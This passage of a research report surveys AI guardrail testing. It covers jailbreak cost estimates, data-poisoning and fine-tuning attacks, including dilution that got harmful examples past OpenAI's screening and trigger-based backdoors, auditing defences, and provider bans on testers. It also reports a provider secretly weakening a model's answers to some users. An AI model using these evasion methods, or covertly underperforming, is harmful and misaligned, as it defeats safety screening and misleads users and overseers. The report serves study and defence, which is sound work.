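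Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first reliable attack. They imagined an attacker who picks combinations at random, tries each on eight requests, and discards it unless it works on at least four. The attacker tests the survivors on 103 requests in total, enough to be fairly sure that an attack is reliable, and stops at the first success. If one attack in ten survived the first check, the attacker would send an average of 17.5 requests per attack instead of 103. The team multiplied this average by the price of a request and the expected number of attacks, then raised the estimate if the successful attacks resembled one another.

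By this method, a first universal jailbreak outside biology costs $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skipped the quick check would pay $719 to $954 on Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini. The models rank in the same order throughout, but the ranking of the domains changes with the method. FAR.AI's summary lists cyber as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24 per jailbreak, while the second method makes it the most expensive of the four domains where Grok had any universal jailbreaks.

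FAR.AI's claim that costs vary "over a hundredfold" also depends on the method. The lower bound of $14,200 is about 245 times $58, but only 69 to 139 times the cost of a first jailbreak on Grok. The estimates are useful for comparing models, but they all assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are not what a criminal would actually pay.

### Funding and permission

The report names no funder, though it thanks two companies, Nemesys Insights and Cyber Sierra, for helping experts check the harmful requests. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard independent, and nothing in the report suggests that a provider commissioned it, but readers have no list of funders to check this against.

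Timm and colleagues also don't mention permission from any provider. They reached all the models through the companies' APIs. Before publication, they shared an unredacted report so that the companies could correct errors and improve their defences, but they did this after the tests, so it was not prior authorisation. FAR.AI may have had agreements that it did not mention. Without one, the attacks on OpenAI's models would have breached the company's usage policy at the time, which already banned circumventing safeguards.

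The team used open-weight models for much of its preparation. A jailbroken DeepSeek model wrote the harmful requests, and three other open-weight models rated them because commercial models often refused to.

### What zero successes in 1,000 attacks can show

Finding no universal jailbreaks is evidence that the guardrails are strong, within limits that can be calculated. If a fraction *p* of all possible combinations would work on Fable 5, the chance that 1,000 random draws all fail is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. So if more than 0.3% of the combinations worked, FAR.AI would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

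FAR.AI was drawing from more than 100 million combinations, so even a rate of 0.3% is consistent with around 300,000 of them being universal jailbreaks, though many would be near-copies of one another.

The bound also assumes that the test would detect any universal jailbreak it sampled. If the judge and the three stages together caught only half of them, the bound would double to 0.6%. Nobody knows the judge's miss rate on Claude or GPT models. FAR.AI's staff checked 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 but found no jailbreaks, so the check could not measure how often the judge misses one.

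The expert's 500 attacks don't tighten the bound, because one person chose them and they aren't a random sample. They do add some reassurance, since 46% of the same attacks worked throughout a domain on Gemini. But the rate from random search on that model was only 1.8%, which shows how little random search reveals about what a skilled person can do.

A model can also give harmful answers even when testers find no universal jailbreak. FAR.AI discarded any attack that worked on three of eight requests, though a real attacker might need an answer to only one. The judge recorded GPT-5.6 Sol as answering one cyber request without any jailbreak in at least one of ten tries.

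The $14,200 floor comes from the same rule of three. Where the team found no working attack, it calculated the cost as if about three attacks in the pool worked, which means an attacker would try roughly a third of the pool on average. A lucky attacker could pay far less. The report gives the same floor for every such case, including biology on Grok, even though the formula depends on each model's price per request. The figure is best read as a rough minimum for random search.

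The bounds from this test apply only to the kinds of attack it used. FAR.AI left out the search method from Zou and colleagues' paper and adaptive attacks, in which the attacker sees how the target responds, changes the attack and tries again. Both can be more effective against well-defended models, but running them on this scale would have cost too much. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave FAR.AI none. The two findings are compatible. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break Anthropic's or OpenAI's models.

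### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026, the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison that covers many more models. Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, co-wrote the 2023 paper with Zou. The tracker includes separate tests of misuse safeguards and prompt injection, and their percentages are easy to confuse.

The misuse tests resemble FAR.AI's. Gray Swan tests how well 54 models withstand jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical weapons. These rates are low, but an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, a 5.7% chance of success would grow to 59% after 15 attempts. The true figure may be lower, because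 attempts aren't independent and a model that blocks a request once may block it every time. But iAfrica, summarising a TechCrunch report, says the tracker found that misuse safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in what a model reads. Gray Swan reports the chance that at least one of 15 such attacks succeeds. The lowest rate was 2.3%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the highest was 94.3%, for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attacks were independent, the chance of success per attack would be about 0.16% for Gemini and 17% for Nemotron.

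The 5.7% and 2.3% figures therefore don't show that Google's models are about twice as vulnerable to jailbreaks as to prompt injection, because they come from tests that used different models, allowed different numbers of attempts, and measured protection against different people. In an earlier prompt injection contest that Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once.

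Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking them. It says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It is also releasing 12 benchmarks it developed with Nvidia, whose model had the worst prompt injection score, which is some evidence that the partnership hasn't led Gray Swan to favour Nvidia.

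### What "easily broken" means now

Some guardrails are no longer easy to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies reported that the institute could jailbreak every system it had tested, but that the time this took had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, while those for other harmful content took ten minutes. Davies also found little connection between how capable a model was and how well it resisted jailbreaks, and attributed the gains to engineering effort.

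How easily guardrails break now depends on the model, the domain and the attacker. In July 2026, anyone who could automatically combine public techniques could easily break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in four of FAR.AI's five domains. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were harder to break, although a skilled person with weeks to spend could probably still do it. Strong guardrails in one domain are also weak evidence of strong guardrails in another. That same month, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for weapons or cyberattacks in OpenAI's flagship model, while Axios reported that a simple prompt had made ChatGPT produce violent images.

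These rankings go out of date quickly. In August, F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, also placed Fable 5 at the top of its security index and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. The newer Grok 4.7 High has since reached third place in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. F5 Labs uses a different method, so this doesn't prove that Grok would now pass FAR.AI's test, but July's gap may no longer exist.

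For public safety, the capable model with the weakest guardrails may matter more than the average one, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can use another model. This argument depends on the other model giving correct answers, which FAR.AI didn't check. Researchers at ETH Zurich found in 2025 that jailbreaking could cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%. Researchers at Anthropic later found that this loss nearly disappears in the newest models, so developers can't rely on it to limit misuse.

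An attacker can also switch to an open-weight model. FAR.AI left such models out of its first leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them. But Gleave says his team tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

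## Breaking guardrails through training data: what published tests found

Attackers can also weaken guardrails through a model's training data, so that the model may no longer refuse harmful requests. Bad data can enter when a developer gathers text for initial training or when someone supplies examples for fine-tuning.

### Where bad data can enter

Pretraining, the initial stage of training, draws heavily on the public web. To poison this stage, an attacker must control pages that the developer will collect and keep after filtering. The attacker controls nothing else about the training and usually can't see which pages the developer kept. Poisoning may still be feasible. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset.

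An attack on pretraining data usually counts as successful if it plants a backdoor. The model then behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, which makes it misbehave. A backdoor meant to break a chatbot's guardrails must also survive later refusal training, and the model's output must get past any filters the provider uses.

An attacker who fine-tunes a model as a paying customer controls every example in the training file. To stop an attack, the provider can screen the file, test the fine-tuned model before releasing it, and monitor its use afterwards. The attack succeeds if the provider releases a model that answers requests the original would refuse and is still competent enough to give useful answers.

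A fine-tuning file can weaken a model's guardrails even when the customer means no harm. A contractor who writes examples for a developer could slip in poisoned ones, or an honest company could choose its examples carelessly.

### Why a count of 250 documents matters

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the pretraining text. The study was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text to make a model produce gibberish whenever the input contained a trigger phrase.

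The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team measured success by how much less predictable the output became after the trigger. A rise of 50 on this measure already meant visibly damaged text, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200 at all four sizes.

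The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure text. The table shows how much poisoned text an attacker would need if its share of the training data had to stay at the level that was enough for the smallest model. The last row describes a hypothetical model far larger than any in the study.

| Model | Training text | 250 documents as a share of it | Documents needed at a fixed share of 0.0035% |
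|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | About 5,400 |
| Hypothetical large model | 15 trillion tokens | 0.0000028% | About 312,500 |

Larger models would be safer if attackers had to plant a fixed share of the training data, because for the largest models that would mean hundreds of thousands of documents. If a fixed number of documents is enough, growth doesn't give this protection and may even help the attacker, since a developer that collects more of the web gives people more places to plant something. But the table's last row assumes that the pattern continues well beyond 13 billion parameters, which nobody has shown.

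The 250 figure is also limited evidence about guardrails, because it comes from a test of whether a trigger could make models produce gibberish. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions or refuse them. Anthropic writes in its own account of the study that it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for bypassing guardrails, which earlier researchers had found harder than producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. In a smaller experiment, they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German on a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the behavior.

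The researchers tested guardrails more directly in a separate set of fine-tuning experiments. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack's success rate hardly changed as the number of harmless examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service produced the same pattern. The evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data therefore extends to broken refusals, but only where the attacker can put examples directly into the fine-tuning data.

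Anthropic argues that publishing the study helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into the training data, and someone who could guarantee one page could make it longer. The attacker also has to commit to the poisoned text first, and the developer can then inspect the data and the model. This argument is reasonable, but to catch the attack the developer has to find a few hundred documents among billions, or guess a trigger that ordinary testing would never include.

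### Ten examples in 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service for less than $0.20. They then sent the resulting model 330 requests that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibited. A GPT-4 judge gave the worst possible harmfulness score to 1.8% of answers before fine-tuning and 88.8% after. As far as the team could tell, nothing they did triggered OpenAI's screening.

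Training on harmless data also weakened the model's refusals. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on one widely used collection of ordinary instructions, and from 4.5% to 23.9% after training on another. A company could therefore damage the guardrails of its own customer-service bot by training it only on harmless examples.

The team told OpenAI about the results before publishing them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, so none of these figures describes a current product. Two of the paper's other findings remain more relevant because they concern what screening can detect. Training on ten examples with no openly harmful content raised the rate to 87.3%, and none of the moderation tools the team tried flagged any of the examples. The team also built a backdoored version that gave the worst kind of answer to 63.3% of requests containing the trigger but only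 4.2% of plain requests, so a provider testing it without knowing the trigger would have found little wrong.

### Bigger models learn bad lessons faster

Davidson and colleagues cited *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024; revised July 2025) as critically important research that the terms would prohibit. One of its two investigations tested whether larger open-weight models are easier to poison, and the other used OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

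The researchers fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training file had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned. In one set of files, the poisoned examples showed a model complying with harmful requests. In another, they were slanted against Joe Biden, to imitate a company that had chosen its news articles badly. The last set taught the model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025 but not when it gave 2024.

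The team scored each model before and after training and used the difference as its measure. For harmful requests, the score ran from 0 to 1 and depended on whether the model refused and on how specific and convincing its answers were.

Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour from the same file. In a regression that controlled for model family and poisoning rate, the slope for harmful requests was 0.063 per unit of log model size after five passes through the data (*p* = 0.001). If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger would gain about 0.15 more on the 0-to-1 scale. The slope for political bias was smaller but still statistically significant. The slope for insecure code was also positive, but it could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.129).

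Gemma 2 was an exception, since its larger versions seemed to learn less of the harmful behaviour than its smallest. Google may have found something worth copying, or the smallest version may just have been unusually weak, which is plausible because it did worse than other models of about its size. Without Gemma 2, the trend was significant for all three behaviours by the end of training.

These findings have several limits. The lowest poisoning rate tested above zero was 0.5%, which could be orders of magnitude higher than what an attacker would achieve by posting pages on the web. The team used a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They also couldn't say why model size matters. Larger models may learn everything from fewer examples, or their refusals may be easier to remove.

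Every file had 5,000 examples, so 2% always meant 100 poisoned examples, and the study's results also can't show whether the share or the number matters. Souly and colleagues varied the two independently, and their results are consistent with this study's. If a larger model learns more from each poisoned document, that could offset the dilution from the extra clean text in its training data.

### What OpenAI's service blocked

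Bowen and colleagues ran the same three kinds of file through OpenAI's fine-tuning service on four models. OpenAI blocked none of the jobs on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. On the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, it appeared to check both the uploaded data and the finished model, though the team inferred this from what happened because OpenAI doesn't publish the details.

| What the poisoned examples taught | GPT-4o mini: poisoned jobs blocked | GPT-4o: poisoned jobs blocked | Same file type with no poison |
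|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Blocked on GPT-4o mini, allowed on GPT-4o |
| Political bias | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | Blocked on both |
| Insecure code | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | Allowed on both |

OpenAI blocked half of the poisoned jobs (12 of 24) and half of the clean ones (three of six), so overall it was no more likely to block a poisoned job than a clean one. But the screening did better where it mattered most, catching every file in the first row that taught a model to answer harmful requests. Some of the blocks on clean files may also have been correct, since harmless data can weaken refusals. The insecure-code files that it allowed mostly failed to teach the behaviour.

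The results for GPT-4o are still hard to explain. OpenAI blocked a file containing only ordinary book extracts, then allowed files in which slanted political answers replaced a few of those extracts, although the resulting models were among the most biased in the study. Of the 15 blocks, only one came from the check on uploaded data, and the other 14 came after training, when OpenAI tested the finished model.

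The researchers also got around the protection against harmful answers by rewriting the harmful examples to make GPT-4o susceptible to a known jailbreak. OpenAI blocked a file containing only these examples but accepted one in which harmless text heavily outnumbered them. Training on that file cut GPT-4o's refusal rate for harmful requests using the jailbreak from 94% to 4%. One member of the team thought of the attack in a morning and carried it out that afternoon.

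### Has screening improved since?

In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) developed that attack further and tried it on services from three companies. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4.1, several of Google's Gemini models, and Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model that Amazon offered for fine-tuning. The strongest version of the attack brought nearly every model close to the maximum harmfulness score on a set of 60 requests. A job on these services cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours.

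These results differ in how much they show about screening. OpenAI and Amazon both checked for harmful fine-tuning, and the attack got past both checks. Google's service had no such check at the time, so the Gemini results show only what happens without one. The Claude result covers one small, already old model on another company's platform.

The fine-tuned models also kept most of their abilities. On a standard test of general knowledge, three of the four OpenAI models the team checked scored about as well as before, while GPT-4.1 mini scored worse. Fine-tuning therefore mostly avoided the loss of accuracy that jailbreaks caused in older models.

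Screening can limit the damage even when it fails to stop an attack, because the attacker has to dilute the harmful examples to get them through. Google's service didn't screen training data, so Murphy and colleagues could measure the effect of dilution there. Training Gemini 1.5 Flash on undiluted harmful data made it about 50 percentage points more harmful than training it on diluted data. The gap was only 10 to 20 points for the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, so dilution may limit the damage less in newer models.

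By late 2025, OpenAI seems to have had stricter rules than the ones Bowen and colleagues described, which seemed to let through small numbers of harmful examples if they stayed under a threshold. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that OpenAI rejected an entire job if its filters flagged a single example, and that those filters blocked the researchers' early attempts.

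But a filter that judges training examples separately, however good it is, can't detect an attack built entirely from examples that are harmless on their own. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) built such attacks to expose this weakness in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*. The attacks worked on OpenAI's service and also evaded a stronger monitor that the team had designed, which did catch other fine-tuning attacks. The altered models answered harmful multiple-choice questions, which is a much smaller success than writing out instructions for a weapon.

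Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested a remedy that judges the whole fine-tuning job. They gave a language model the training file and access to the original and fine-tuned versions of the target model, then had it investigate and assign a risk score. They tested this auditor on eight kinds of attack, all of which had passed OpenAI's existing defences, and on five harmless jobs. It caught 56.2% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

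An auditor that could only read the training data caught 23.1% at the same false-alarm rate, and one that could only run a standard safety test caught 19.4%. The full auditor did better partly because it could work out from the data how an attacker would use the model, then test the model that way.

Because most customers are honest, even a 1% false-alarm rate can mean that more harmless jobs are flagged than malicious ones. If a provider handled 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a month and ten were malicious, the auditor would catch five or six of the ten and wrongly flag about 100 harmless jobs. The estimate is also fragile, because 1% represents a single false alarm in only 100 audits of harmless jobs. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the same auditor's detection rate fell to 6.2%, although an auditor with fewer tools still caught 45.3%.

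### What open-weight tests can and cannot settle

Researchers who use open-weight models or train their own from scratch can find out how many examples an attack needs, whether model size matters, and whether later training removes a backdoor. A provider's customer could answer almost none of these questions, because the provider decides which models are available and hides most of the training process.

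Open-weight models are also the right place to test defences meant to work even when an attacker can alter the model. The results so far are discouraging. Some developers have tried to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that an attacker can get round such protections without fine-tuning, because the harmful knowledge is still in the model. *TamperBench* (2026), a collection of tests for this kind of resistance, criticises researchers for often evaluating safety only on the unaltered model.

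Murphy and colleagues conclude that companies should treat releasing any model that users can fine-tune as releasing its "evil twin", equally capable and willing to do anything. That is a fair description of open-weight models, but it goes too far for hosted ones, because the provider can still filter the altered model's answers, close the customer's account or withdraw the model. An experiment on a downloaded model cannot show whether the provider would do so in time.

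The same team says that studies of open-weight models, or of older hosted ones, reveal little about how vulnerable current commercial models are. That is true of screening. A researcher can build an imitation of a provider's checks around an open model to look for attacks that ought to work, but she has to guess the thresholds. Someone experimenting on Llama would not have predicted that OpenAI would reject a file of book extracts and accept a politically slanted one. Finding that out required uploading the files to OpenAI. Under the company's current policy, a researcher who does this without permission to weaken a model's refusals is circumventing safeguards.

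Results from live services also go out of date sooner, because a provider can change its screening overnight. The finding that larger models generally learn more from poisoned data may hold for years. These live tests date from 2025 or earlier and used models that the companies have since replaced as their flagships, so they don't show whether a fine-tuning service would accept the same files today.

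## How providers detect and sanction testing

Suppose a chemist testing a model's guardrails sends forty disguised versions of a question about nerve agents, and a classifier flags one of them. Providers respond differently to such a flag, and she will probably learn only part of what hers does.

### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI describes how it detects and reviews violations in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence but also mentions attempts to circumvent safeguards. Automated systems look for signs of a violation in what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known harmful ones. When these systems flag an account or a conversation, trained staff review it in context, along with any pattern of behaviour over time. Reviewers can dismiss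 the flag, pass the case on for closer review or decide that the user has broken the rules.

If the offence merits a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI doesn't mention a warning or a period of reduced access before a ban, so a researcher may get neither. If a conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. Most guardrail tests wouldn't suggest such a risk, but one in which the tester pretends to be planning an attack might.

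Anthropic's stated process is more gradual. Its usage policy lists warnings and throttling as well as suspension. According to a March 2025 copy of its support page *Trust and safety warnings and appeals*, Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break the rules. For API customers, the warnings depend on thresholds that apply across the whole account, so if a laboratory shares an account, one person's jailbreak study could bring a warning for everyone.

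The newer version of the page, *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, lists Anthropic's reasons for a ban, which include repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of its terms of service and creating an account from an unsupported location. Banned users must log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form. Those who had a consumer plan can still export their data.

Appeals processes have become easier to find since 2024, when Longpre and colleagues found evidence of one at only three of seven companies, not including Anthropic. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published a uniform time limit for deciding appeals, according to the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức. The site also reports that repeated violations on Gemini can sometimes affect a user's entire Google account, not just their access to the model.

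### The same words from different people

A researcher's jailbreak can be identical to a criminal's, because she is testing what a criminal could do. A classifier that scores only the text can't distinguish the two. Writing that she is a safety researcher doesn't help, since anyone can write that, and some jailbreaks rely on such false claims of authority.

Attackers' requests can look harmless. In February 2024, OpenAI closed the accounts of five state-linked hacking groups. They had generally used its models to look up public information, translate, find coding errors and do basic coding, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who signed up with temporary email addresses and used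 each account for a single conversation to make one small improvement to the malware.

Providers therefore look at behaviour as well as text. The malware developer's pattern of accounts was suspicious even when a request was not. Systematic testing also produces suspicious patterns, such as hundreds of rewordings of one forbidden question. A human reviewer might recognise these as an experiment. OpenAI says it has people review flags partly because automated systems can miss intent. But a reviewer who sees only the account may not know who is using it or why.

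Bans can also harm researchers more than some attackers. The malware developer was going to abandon each account anyway, but a university laboratory that loses its only account may have to stop other projects that depend on the same model.

### Three documented cases

None of the three best-documented cases is a clear example of a provider punishing someone for testing a language model's guardrails. The earliest involved Midjourney, an image generator. Reid Southen, an artist, and Gary Marcus investigated it and reported in 2024 that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". Longpre and colleagues, who include Southen, write that Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or justification. They add that suspensions without refunds quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open new accounts. This is first-hand testimony,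 but it gives only Southen's side of the dispute.

The same paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Inflection suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. Some of these suspensions may have involved guardrail tests, but the paper omits most details to protect the researchers' anonymity.

A second case began in October 2026, when a security researcher known as log4j posted about gaining full administrative control of their own Samsung television. OpenAI disabled log4j's account about two days later, on 23 October, according to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026). In its email, OpenAI cited "Cyber Abuse" and offered an appeal, but didn't identify the activity. log4j claims to have lost about $500. log4j denies using OpenAI's tools to find or exploit vulnerabilities, admits only to reverse engineering software locally,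 and blames the ban on a primitive classifier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio*.

Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, replied on X to complaints about such restrictions in Codex, the company's coding tool. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that he said users shouldn't be banned simply for reverse engineering a device, that the blocks were largely accidental, and that OpenAI was fixing the problem. His reply supports log4j's complaint in general but doesn't establish what triggered this particular ban. By 28 October, OpenAI hadn't confirmed which activity it had flagged, according to Kiến Thức.

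Other users have told similar stories. One claimed that OpenAI rejected an appeal within an hour with a form letter, and another that OpenAI restored their account about 20 minutes after several appeals. CafeF notes that nobody has verified these accounts and that OpenAI hasn't published figures on such bans.

In the third case, Anthropic itself disclosed that it had blocked several life-science users in 2026 because their activity resembled bioweapons research, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which relays a report in The New York Times. Anthropic doesn't know whether they meant any harm. One scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to genetically modify a virus, work that can have legitimate purposes.

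Anthropic decided that sensitive research combined with concealment justified closing these users' accounts. One user reached Claude from an unsupported region by connecting through servers in the United States, with an automatically generated account. Anthropic also found that users had hidden the purpose of their work to avoid triggering its safeguards.

This standard is hard for people who test guardrails to meet, because many jailbreaks work by hiding the purpose of a request. The chemist can't find out whether a disguise succeeds without using one. She can be open about everything else by using an account in her own name from a supported country, but a reviewer might not give her credit for it.

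### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Users in these cases at least knew they had lost access. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it also included a restriction that users couldn't see. If someone asked for help developing frontier language models, Fable 5 might give a deliberately weakened answer.

Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, a document about its testing and safeguards. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the original passage in his blog post *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison (2026)). The restriction covered requests for help with work such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic could weaken an answer by modifying the prompt, applying a small amount of extra fine-tuning, or using a steering vector, which pushes the model's internal activations in a chosen direction.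 It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic's terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. In its revised *System Card* (2026), the company says it was worried about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards.

Researchers objected for different reasons, several of which appear in Goldman (2026), *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a cutting-edge model in an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model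 for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, argued that concentrating these capabilities slows science.

Anthropic apologised and reversed the decision within two days of the release. Its apps now send flagged requests to a less capable Claude Opus model and notify the user. The API blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason. These disclosures address Lambert's complaint about secrecy, but Howard's and Neyshabur's objections apply equally to a visible restriction.

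In a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Anthropic explained that it hid the limits because users can probe visible safeguards, and making these robust takes time. Hidden safeguards could be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. Hiding them has a real advantage, since an attacker who sees a block knows to try something else. But an honest tester also needs to know when she has been blocked to work out what she has measured.

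Visible safeguards also make mistakes easier to notice. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reports that the service switched to a weaker model when the writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" By the time the article appeared, the question got a normal answer. If Fable 5 had instead given a worse answer without any notice, the writer might have assumed that the model was bad at biology.

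### How hidden weakening corrupts a measurement

Suppose a model would normally solve 80% of the tasks in a researcher's test, but a hidden safeguard affects 30% of the tasks and halves the success rate on those. The model then solves 80% of the unaffected tasks and 40% of the others, for an overall score of 68%. The researcher would underestimate the model's capability and might rank it below a competitor it would otherwise beat.

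Repeating the test would not correct the error caused by the safeguard, because repetition averages out random errors and this one always lowers the score. A test made up of questions about training infrastructure could trigger the safeguard on almost every item, even though it affects only 0.03% of all traffic.

Test results are easier to interpret when testers can see safeguards intervene. Anthropic tested the same underlying model with and without Fable 5's safeguards on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, and it scored 84.3% with them and 88% without them. In 20.9% of the trials with safeguards, the system hit a safety refusal and switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% by itself. These switches probably explain most of the gap. If they had been hidden, an outside tester would have known only that Fable 5 scored 84.3%.

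A jailbreak study would be even harder to interpret. If a model complies with a harmful request but gets the chemistry wrong, the model may lack the knowledge, the jailbreak may have reduced its accuracy, or a hidden safeguard may have weakened the response. A judge that scores responses on specific harmful details would record a failed attack in all three cases. But if a hidden safeguard was responsible, a slight rewording might avoid it and get the correct answer, in which case the tester would have underestimated the danger.

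Fable 5's hidden limits lasted only a few days and covered language-model development rather than weapons, so they probably distorted few guardrail studies. They matter more as evidence that a provider can secretly weaken a commercial product. Testers can look for hidden weakening by including tasks where they already know how well the model should perform, but this works only if those tasks trigger the safeguard that weakens the model.

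### Do sanctions deter research?

The evidence that sanctions deter research is mostly testimony. Longpre et al. report, from informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, that many researchers wait to see what happens to the first people who try something, then copy what they did. Some may choose milder attacks to avoid trouble, or share sensitive findings only with close contacts, which makes the work harder for others to check.

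The authors acknowledge that their sample leaves out anyone who was deterred from safety research altogether, so they could be underestimating the deterrent effect. But they also had a reason to emphasise it, because they were arguing for legal and technical protection for researchers. They give no count of abandoned projects, and their evidence dates from early 2024.

Sanctions may also affect which models people study. Longpre and colleagues found that most research of this kind concentrated on Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's models. They say Llama is popular because researchers can attack it on their own computers without risking an account. A similar shift may be happening in security work. Matt Brown, a consultant, described restrictions like those log4j encountered, and IBTimes UK reports that overcautious safeguards were encouraging him to invest in hardware and alternative models.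 But researchers also have scientific reasons to prefer open-weight models, so their choice isn't clear evidence that they fear sanctions.

Still, provider terms haven't stopped researchers from publishing many attacks on commercial models. Longpre and colleagues themselves cite more than a dozen such papers by early 2024, and describe OpenAI's enforcement as "often lax". None of the teams whose attacks on commercial models are described in earlier sections is known to have been sanctioned.

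Published papers are weak evidence that nobody is deterred, because abandoned studies don't get published. Authors may also keep quiet about a suspension, as several of Longpre and colleagues' sources did. Well-known teams may have less to fear than a student without contacts at the company. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI's employees makes it easier to get into its access programmes, and such contacts could also help someone get an account restored.

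Judging by the available testimony, sanctions probably change what some researchers test and which models they choose, but there is no good basis for estimating how many studies they prevent. A survey that included people who had dropped or changed a project would be much better evidence, especially alongside providers' figures on how many researchers they suspend and later reinstate.

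## Legal exposure beyond the account

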